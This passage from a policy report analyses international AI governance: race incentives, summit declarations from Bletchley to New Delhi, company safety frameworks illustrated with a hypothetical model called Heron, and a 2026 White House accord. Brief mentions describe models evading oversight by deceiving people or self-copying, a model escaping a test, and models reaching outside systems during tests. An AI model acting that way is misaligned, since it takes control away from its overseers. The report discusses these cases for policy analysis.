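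Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful would be the most dangerous to lose control of, and would give rivals a reason to bomb the data centres before it was finished. Both sides should therefore prefer mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman recognise that this argument is weak where a government agrees about the danger but still thinks defeat by a rival more likely.

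*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This is some evidence that China sees a shared danger, but it does not show that China would slow AI development to prevent an emergency.

Experiments offer limited evidence about how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe. Players were more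 likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and when they were falling behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the volunteers were not running companies. Still, the results suggest that reassuring people about a rival may change their behaviour more than warning them again about risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article, reproduces the post. At recent rates, six weeks of progress adds about two points on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic accepted this delay while OpenAI was roughly level with it, so a company can clearly wait alone, although a six-month delay would be a much harder test.

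The answer probably depends on what the companies are deciding. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from strategic scenarios, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That division is plausible, because running the same tests as a rival costs a company little, so published promises may be enough. Holding back a more capable model could lose a company the market, and few would do so for long without proof that their rivals were doing the same.

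### Acting before the evidence arrives

Governments also face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which they risk acting too early or too late. Suppose a disaster would cost 100, and safeguards that cost 2 a year would halve its probability. The safeguards are worth buying if the yearly probability is above 4%. If the true figure is 1%, a government that acts loses a net 1.5 a year on average. If it is 10%, a government that waits loses 3. When experts cannot say which figure is closer, this calculation does not settle whether a government should act now.

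Evidence arrives slowly, partly because developers keep much of it to themselves and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. A major law also usually takes years to draft and put into effect, and early rules can become outdated. For example, some governments decided which models to regulate by setting thresholds for the computing power used in training. Developers then found that they could improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which those thresholds do not count.

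The sensible response is to begin with measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce evidence, such as incident reporting. If the risk turns out to be small, little is lost. This doesn't work for decisions that can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights.

The dilemma gives countries reasons both to work together and to act separately. Test results are useful to everyone, so each government is tempted to let another pay for them, and sharing the cost would produce more. But if countries adopted common rules early, they would all make the same mistake, with no different approach to compare it with. Bengio and colleagues also list lost sovereignty and slow negotiations as drawbacks of coordination. On this evidence, the case for sharing research is stronger than that for setting common limits now.

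### The case for national action

Opponents of international rules think the United States is safer if it stays ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump telling reporters in September, shortly after he and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, "We're leading by at least a year." He added that a country in the lead should not open up its work to others. A country that is 12 months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be nine months ahead. If it signs an agreement and its rival cheats, it may not find out until it has lost the lead.

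Someone would have to give up some of the US lead to make time for safety work, but Trump said in the same remarks that the country would not be "putting on brakes". The national lead also doesn't protect a company from its American rivals. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped for three months, it would fall behind the other long before it fell behind China.

A national law could solve that problem without a treaty. Amodei argued in September that regulating all American frontier companies "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. As long as the leading developers are in one country, its government can set the fine for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma without other governments' agreement. This is probably the best argument against rushing into a treaty, though relying on a national law leaves every other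 country dependent on American law.

Export controls are another substitute for an agreement. They can slow a rival without its consent and without anyone having to trust its reports. American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China were still in dispute when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

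Governments can also restrict access to models. The June order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only foreign nationals, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). But the company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning. The episode showed how quickly a government can act alone, and how easily it can cut off its allies and its own citizens. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to Europe's access to frontier models than European regulation.

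These controls limit who can use a model or buy chips, but they don't make American developers more careful. They would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of Australia's Medicare portal.

Open-weight models limit what any agreement can achieve. If ten developers could each release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. A single release is enough to defeat the agreement's purpose, and it could come from a developer that never signed. Poorer countries and independent researchers also have good reasons to want open weights, because they can adapt the models cheaply and keep sensitive data on their own machines, so their governments may refuse to sign a ban.

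An agreement could still delay the spread of dangerous abilities, though it would not prevent it permanently. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few developers can reach the frontier first, and open-weight models follow some months later. If the frontier moved more slowly, open-weight models would probably arrive later too, and hospitals would have longer to repair their systems. Open-weight developers could also agree to remove dangerous material from their training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as safeguards added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

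Finally, some people suspect that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to its own advantage. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told him and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead". In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the two companies are the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. They also have selfish reasons to be careful, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous lawsuits.

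Sacks is right that each company can slow down alone, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. Slowing down together is legally harder, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate talks between companies, but Sacks calls the result a cartel.

The economic complaint is that an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this point and adds that the American airline regulator approved no new major carriers in 40 years. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, and half if it were $10 million. In response to Sacks's 2025 accusation, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that simple rules can include thresholds that protect start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses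 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

A threshold answers the complaint for small companies that build on other people's models, but it helps less with a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would need expensive audits before it had many customers. Sacks also objects to the choice of auditor, saying METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report counts in its favour, but a rule that left one organisation to inspect every company would give rivals a fair reason to distrust the results. Governments could reduce both problems by paying for the audits and licensing several competing auditors.

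## What have governments agreed at the AI summits?

Governments signed five main declarations at the four AI summits from 2023 to 2026. None is legally binding, and a country that ignores one faces no penalty. The declarations differ in who signed them, how precisely they describe the risks and how much the signatories agreed to do.

| Declaration | Signatories | US | UK | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
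| Bletchley (2023) | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, leaders (2024) | 10 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul, ministers (2024) | 27 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris (2025) | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi (2026) | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the EU and eight countries signed all five texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The United States and China, which produce most of the leading models, have signed the same text only at Bletchley and New Delhi.

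### Bletchley: a shared description of the risk

The United States and China were both in the small group of countries that agreed to the first declaration, but Russia was not. New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government.

The signatories were concerned about disinformation as well as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They worried that people would deliberately misuse frontier models, and that developers might fail to make the models follow human intentions. They attributed part of the danger to how poorly people understand what the most capable models can do.

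In response, the governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate". They said developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. A government could meet these commitments by funding some research and writing a policy paper.

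Even so, the scientific part produced results, including the *International AI Safety Report*. The governments also agreed to support an international research network on frontier safety. When there is no penalty for breaking a promise, countries are most likely to keep promises of this kind, because no country has to hold back while a rival moves ahead.

### Seoul: two declarations in two days

On 21 May 2024, leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The declaration mentions AI's "unprecedented advancements" but names no specific dangerous ability. It made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety, a change from Bletchley that affected every later summit. Its most practical part was support for creating or expanding AI safety institutes and for sharing methods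 between them. The institutes' international network followed six months later.

Ministers from a larger group of countries were much more specific the next day. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has the same signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, except that it adds Mexico and New Zealand and lacks Brazil, China and Ireland. China took part in the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which gives no reason why China did not sign.

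The ministers recognised two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help "non-state actors" to make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. The term "non-state actors" includes terrorists but excludes governments, and the ministers pointed to existing treaties for governments' own weapons programmes.

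Hacking is not on the list, although the Bletchley signatories had named cybersecurity six months earlier. The omission looks worse now because the evidence of danger has since become stronger for hacking than for biology.

The ministers also accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries and in promoting credible outside evaluation of models developed there. This mattered most for the United States, because few other signatories had a leading developer.

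Their most ambitious plan was to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

The British government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". But the ministers promised only to work on proposals, not to adopt them, and did not say who would write the proposals or what would happen if a developer crossed a threshold. Sixteen companies signed separate pledges at the same summit.

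### What became of the shared thresholds

Other industries already have thresholds of this kind. As the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains, the American aviation regulator's limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one per billion flight hours. At that limit, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

AI has no agreed equivalent, and experts do not even agree on what a threshold should measure. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements on the subject. They distinguished four types:

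- A training compute threshold depends on how much computing power a developer used to train the model.
- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate.
- A risk threshold depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.
- A red line is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and that governments should be able to enforce it. They did not want companies or governments to set thresholds alone, and most thought a company should publicly disclose when a model crosses one. But they could not agree on what else the company should do, how to justify a particular threshold, or how many levels there should be.

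They also disagreed about using computing power as a threshold. Some liked the idea because computing power is easy to measure and outsiders can check it, while others thought developers would game the threshold or that it would soon become ineffective. They widely agreed that computing power should not be the only test of whether a model is too dangerous.

The survey may overstate support for thresholds because it had no direct question about whether they were a good idea. Some participants raised doubts about this anyway. The results are also from 2024, before there was public evidence of how models performed in the more demanding hacking tests and the laboratory trial of 2025.

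Four days before the signing in Paris, the OECD and the UK institute brought AI developers together with experts on nuclear and aviation safety. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) describes the meeting as part of an effort to build international agreement, citing the ambition ministers had set in Seoul. Participants pointed out that frontier AI has little accident history from which to estimate risk, and that general-purpose models can cause harm in too many ways for aviation's method to apply directly. Others objected that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

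Several participants also found it hard to translate an acceptable level of risk into a test that a model could pass or fail. Suppose governments agreed that models may add at most 10 expected deaths a year from biological attacks, and that an attack would kill a million people. If the yearly chance of an attack without models is 1 in 10,000, models may multiply that chance by no more than 1.1. If it is 1 in 10 million, they may multiply it by up to 101. Governments could therefore agree on how much risk to accept and still set very different capability thresholds if they disagreed about how likely an attack was without models.

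This uncertainty was a good reason to be cautious about precise numbers, but governments could still have adopted rougher thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged them to set interim thresholds at the Paris summit and revise them as the science improved, arguing that reasonable but imperfect limits would protect the public better than waiting. Developers had already published their own thresholds despite the same uncertainty.

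The meeting left open how to measure thresholds, how to agree on them and what to do when a model crosses one. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a threshold or a plan to set one.

When Schuett and colleagues published their full results in August 2025, they still thought it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Companies kept using their own thresholds, and the EU built some into its rules, but the 27 countries that had aimed for a common standard did not agree on one at either of the next two summits. The obstacles included the technical difficulty, the lack of an organisation responsible for finishing the work, and the next host's other priorities.

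### Paris: safety becomes one topic among many

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The copy of its statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including China and India. Six countries that had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul did not sign this one: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US.

The signatories called the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift" but described mostly social and economic changes. Their priorities included wider access to AI, competitive markets, jobs and energy use. On safety, they praised the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They did not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of human control.

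The summit's practical results reflected these priorities. Its founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. None of these measures would require a developer to test a model before release.

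The British and American refusals seem to have had opposite causes, as the Law Gazette noted. Twycross (2025), a British minister, told a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the statement but had declined to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder national security questions. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

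The US government gave no official reason, but Vice-President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He was also worried about competition with China, and told other countries that cheap technology from authoritarian states would leave them dependent on those states, according to DW.

The British explanation is plausible, since the statement left out the severe risks that Britain had put on the agenda at Bletchley. But critics were not convinced, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything specific in the text that the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance or national security. This suggests that either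 the government had lowered its standard or those gaps were not its only reason for refusing to sign the earlier statement.

### New Delhi: more signatures and fewer demands

Russia and Ukraine endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Iran and Israel. Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye had each signed at least one earlier declaration but are missing from this one.

Reports gave several different totals for the number of signatories. They are consistent once the dates and the international organisations are taken into account:

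- By 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text, as The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) gave 88, the two figures combined, although its headline called them all nations.
- By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU, which leaves out the second organisation.
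- The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. One more country must therefore have joined after 24 February.

The declaration has seven themes, ranging from AI in science to energy efficiency. The signatories called AI's arrival a turning point in technology, but did not discuss how quickly models were improving or name any dangerous abilities. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use the words "risk" or "safety".

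At Bletchley in 2023, governments said that deepening their understanding of potential risks was "especially urgent". By 2026, their wording had changed to "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

The signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes. One is a charter on spreading access to AI, and another is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The collection could help a country that cannot afford to develop its own tests. Endorsing the declaration does not require a government to join any of the schemes, test models or report incidents.

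This helps explain why the United States signed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Brookings suggests that Washington may accept international cooperation as long as it is voluntary and creates no new governing body. The contrast with Paris supports this reading, since the signatories there endorsed a United Nations process on AI governance, whereas the New Delhi text does not mention the UN and includes a promise to respect national sovereignty.

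### Did the summits lose their purpose?

The summits' focus began to move away from severe risk before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In May 2024, leaders in Seoul put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and the Biden administration was among the signatories. Trump's government later reinforced the change.

This is partly because most countries use frontier models but don't develop them. Brookings found that much of the world wanted a share of the benefits and feared being excluded by cost, regulation or AI systems that did not suit local needs. For example, a health ministry that wants a model to work in its patients' languages has little use for a threshold that only American and Chinese developers could cross. India, the first host from the Global South, made access and affordability central to its summit.

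Commercial interests also weighed against new restrictions. At New Delhi, American officials promoted a programme to export US chips, cloud services and models, with financing from several government agencies. They presented it as a way for other countries to gain more control over their own AI. Those countries would still depend on American suppliers, but the offer was easier to accept than new restrictions.

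People who think the summits have been diluted can point out that governments left New Delhi without agreeing what they would do about a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld about two months later because of its hacking ability. Brookings called the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", though it also saw value in the discussions there.

The case for the wider agenda is that India opened its summit to 300,000 people, whereas Bletchley was a closed event. S. Krishnan, a senior official at India's technology ministry, described this as a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. The summit also brought in governments that had no say in the earlier declarations, even though a cyberattack or epidemic could harm their citizens.

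Access can also improve safety. A country with its own AI specialists is better able to find flaws in its hospital software or check a developer's claims. Safety also remained on the programme. Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report* in New Delhi, and other sessions covered how to test models that had become too capable for existing benchmarks.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly measuring different things. The number of participating countries more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Governments gave up no binding protections, because the earlier declarations contained none, but they did drop unfinished work on thresholds for severe risks, whose results they had hoped to discuss by a set date. Wider participation did not require this, since a smaller group could have continued the work and reported back to the full summit, much as the safety institutes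 do their technical work in their own network.

It is less certain that continuing would have produced an agreement. China had not signed the threshold pledge, and the US administration that took office in 2025 was openly hostile to international rules. A common standard that neither country joined would have covered few frontier developers, but it might still have given other governments a basis for deciding which models to allow into their markets.

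### What Switzerland wants from Geneva

Switzerland's two priorities for the Geneva summit are prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second gives safety a more prominent place than it had in New Delhi, but it refers to how people use AI, whereas the ministers in Seoul had also wanted thresholds for how companies design and develop it.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) calls for partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the event. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to carry out these aims. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It will accept sponsorship but promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcome.

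Swiss officials also want to establish "stable and effective processes" for international talks on AI governance, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). This could matter more than the choice of theme, because the summits have no permanent secretariat and each host sets its own agenda. Work begun at one summit can easily lapse at the next. A small standing staff could have continued work on the threshold proposals between Seoul and Paris. The Federal Council has not yet explained what the new processes would be, and its plans as of August 2026 include no specific work on frontier models or thresholds.

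## What have AI companies promised?

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set their own risk thresholds in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a day before ministers in Seoul announced their plan for shared ones. The commitments are the most detailed of the main joint pledges that leading AI companies have made since 2023, and the only ones that include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

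Nine of the 16 companies were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had two each, and Canada, China and France had one each. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20. Three of the signatories are Chinese, although China's government did not sign the ministers' statement. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese makers of open-weight models, have not signed the pledge.

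### The eight Seoul commitments

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and to use it to show how it was meeting eight commitments. An archive of AI policy documents reproduces the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Five of the commitments are about managing risk. The companies promised to:

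1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close each model is to them. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders.
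3. Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased weights.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and keep checking that the safeguards are adequate.

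The next commitment is about accountability:

6. Keep to the first five commitments, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources this requires.

The last two are about transparency:

7. Publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the details with trusted parties, such as the government of the country where they have their headquarters.
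8. Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

A company can base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The main condition is that people should be able to assess whether a model has crossed them. A promise not to release a model that "helps most novices through every step on this list" would meet this condition, but a promise not to release a "dangerous" model would not, because nobody could say when it applied.

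The words "unless adequately mitigated" mean that a dangerous ability does not by itself lead to a halt. The company may instead add safeguards and measure the risk that remains. This is sensible when people can use a model only through the company's own service, where the company controls the filters. It is much less reassuring for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters.

The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Zhipu.ai signed them, and its open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matched the hacking ability that AISI had found in the best closed models four months earlier. Read literally, the commitments exclude GLM-5.2 because it was slightly behind the frontier when it came out, though a company might not want to defend that reading in public.

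Governments also get unequal access to information about American models. American officials should receive more than the public version of a company's report, which is all that British or Kenyan officials can count on.

### One model, from test to decision

A safety framework turns the commitments into a procedure. Suppose a company that signed in Seoul is preparing a model called Heron to offer through its own website.

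1. **Choosing the risks.** The commitments refer to "severe risks" without listing them. The company decides to test whether Heron helps with biological weapons and hacking, and decides against testing whether it can copy itself.
2. **Setting the threshold.** For biology, the company plans a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory planning tasks. It consults outside experts and then decides that an uplift of 20 percentage points over web search would be intolerable. It could have chosen 10 or 30, since nobody else has to approve the number.
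3. **Running the test.** The company decides to recruit 200 people and give them a day each. Of the 100 with web search, 40 succeed. Of the 100 with Heron, 62 succeed, so the measured uplift is 22 points.
4. **Reading the result.** With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 36 points. If the company goes by the central estimate, Heron has crossed the threshold. If it wants to be nearly certain before it acts, Heron has not. The company decides which standard to use.
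5. **Adding safeguards.** The company adds a filter that blocks suspicious questions and repeats the trial, and the uplift falls to 6 points. But a skilled tester gets past the filter after two days of trying. The company decides whether the filter is still adequate.
6. **Making the decision.** The company's leaders judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and they release Heron. If they had planned to publish its weights, the 22 points measured without the filter would have been the relevant figure.
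7. **Reporting.** The company publishes a summary that leaves out how the tester beat the filter. That is reasonable, because the details would help other people do the same. But the company also decides what else is too sensitive to publish.

Outsiders can advise at several of these points, but the company makes every decision, including how much evidence to collect. Narrowing the trial's uncertainty to 5 points either way would take about 730 people in each group. A trial of that size would be expensive and could delay the release, so the company has a reason to accept a less precise result.

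Now suppose the filter does not work and the uplift stays at 22 points. The company has promised not to deploy Heron if safeguards "cannot be applied" to keep the risk below the threshold, but it decides when it has tried hard enough. The commitments do not define "deploy" either, so the company might argue that its own researchers can keep using Heron while they improve the filter, even though a model used internally can still escape a test or leak.

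The company could also raise its threshold to 30 points. The signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them. Some flexibility is necessary because the science is immature, but this clause would also let a company raise a threshold just after a model crosses it.

Even so, a framework is more useful than a general promise to be careful. Once the company has published a limit of 20 points, employees, customers and journalists can ask why it released a model that scored 22. It would have to explain the release or a change to the limit, which may embarrass it but carries no legal penalty. A framework also has advantages over a law, because the company's staff know its models better than any regulator does, and the company can revise a framework much faster than a parliament can amend a law.

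### The White House commitments of 2023

The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed a list of "current best practices", nearly all of which came from voluntary commitments that seven American companies made to President Biden's administration in July 2023. Those companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team new models for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. The text, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, gives biology and hacking as examples. An annotated version by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, makes clear that this testing should take place before release.

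The other promises were broader. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists protection against hackers and disloyal insiders, a way for outsiders to report flaws, and labels such as watermarks for AI-generated content. The companies also agreed to report their systems' capabilities and limitations, study risks to society, and use AI on problems of public importance.

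The 2023 commitments set no threshold above which a model would be too dangerous to release. A company could have tested Heron, found that it gave dangerous help and released it anyway, as long as it reported the model's capabilities and limitations. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

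Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. This exempted models already on sale. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would cover most of today's models, including cheap ones. If it meant the date of each release, they would not cover a model that only matched a rival's best, as GPT-6.2 Astra roughly did with Claude Fable 5.2. The Seoul text closed this gap by covering models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

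The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The wording leaves open whether a European or Californian law would be enough to end them.

### New Delhi: usage data and languages

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 have a different purpose. According to Global Government Forum, the participants, which include global frontier companies and Indian ones, voluntarily committed to produce evidence on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. They also committed to work with governments on datasets and benchmarks for languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly.

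Neither commitment addresses dual-use risk. Data on how accountants use a chatbot will not show whether the chatbot helps a novice grow a virus. The work on languages could have some safety value, because developers could use it to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Bengali as in English. But its stated aim is to make AI work well for more people, which is useful in a country with as many languages as India.

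### The White House accord of September 2026

The companies addressed severe risk again on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the terms, which require four layers of control.

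The company that made Heron would have to do the following:

- monitor Heron's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. This covers hacking, biology and chemistry, and the company must also ensure that Heron does not break into other systems by accident.
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
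- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
- appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to receive the reports and ensure that staff fix what the auditors find.

The accord's main advance over the Seoul commitments is that companies promise to have an external auditor assess whether they follow their frameworks. Under the Seoul commitments, a company only has to explain how, if at all, outsiders are involved in checking this.

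However, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could confirm that Heron's filter blocks the questions the company designed it to block, but is not asked to judge whether 20 points was a sensible limit or whether Heron should be on sale. Similarly, a financial auditor checks a company's accounts without judging whether its products are safe.

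The four layers include no threshold and no promise to halt. They require the company to fix problems but do not specify what should happen to the model in the meantime. This fits the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a signatory, had argued earlier that month that each company was responsible for safe deployment and that a coordinated pause was the wrong approach. A few days later, he said that if laboratories could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026).

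The signatories hope that the controls will give customers and the public confidence, but none of the four layers requires publishing the auditor's findings or sending them to the government. The reports go to the board, so a customer would know that an audit had taken place but might not know what it had found.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and quoted Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calling it "a start". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord created no new regulatory requirements, but the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the controls into law later.

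The accord gained some deadlines when Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would put the internal controls in place, all by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim to" have the board committees meet by that date.

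LaCasse points out in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed these dates. Fixed dates do make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but it will be harder to tell whether an auditor hired within four weeks has the skill and access to do the job.

### The Dumfries House Principles

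The newest and broadest text is the Dumfries House Principles on AI. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then held confidential talks with them and with people from government, universities and civil society. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the principles on 4 December. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

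Reports differ on whether this amounts to a company pledge. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, while Freedom Bunker reports that none had formally signed. Royal sources said the companies had shown voluntary support by helping to draft the principles and attending the launch. "Supporters" is the safer term, particularly since the foundation's announcement lists no signatories.

Most of the ten principles would be hard to oppose. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists among them sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly and making AI "safe, honest, and transparent by design". The "practical implications" under each principle are more specific. One is that when AI helps to decide something as serious as a person's medical care, schooling or court case, that person should be able to appeal to a human.

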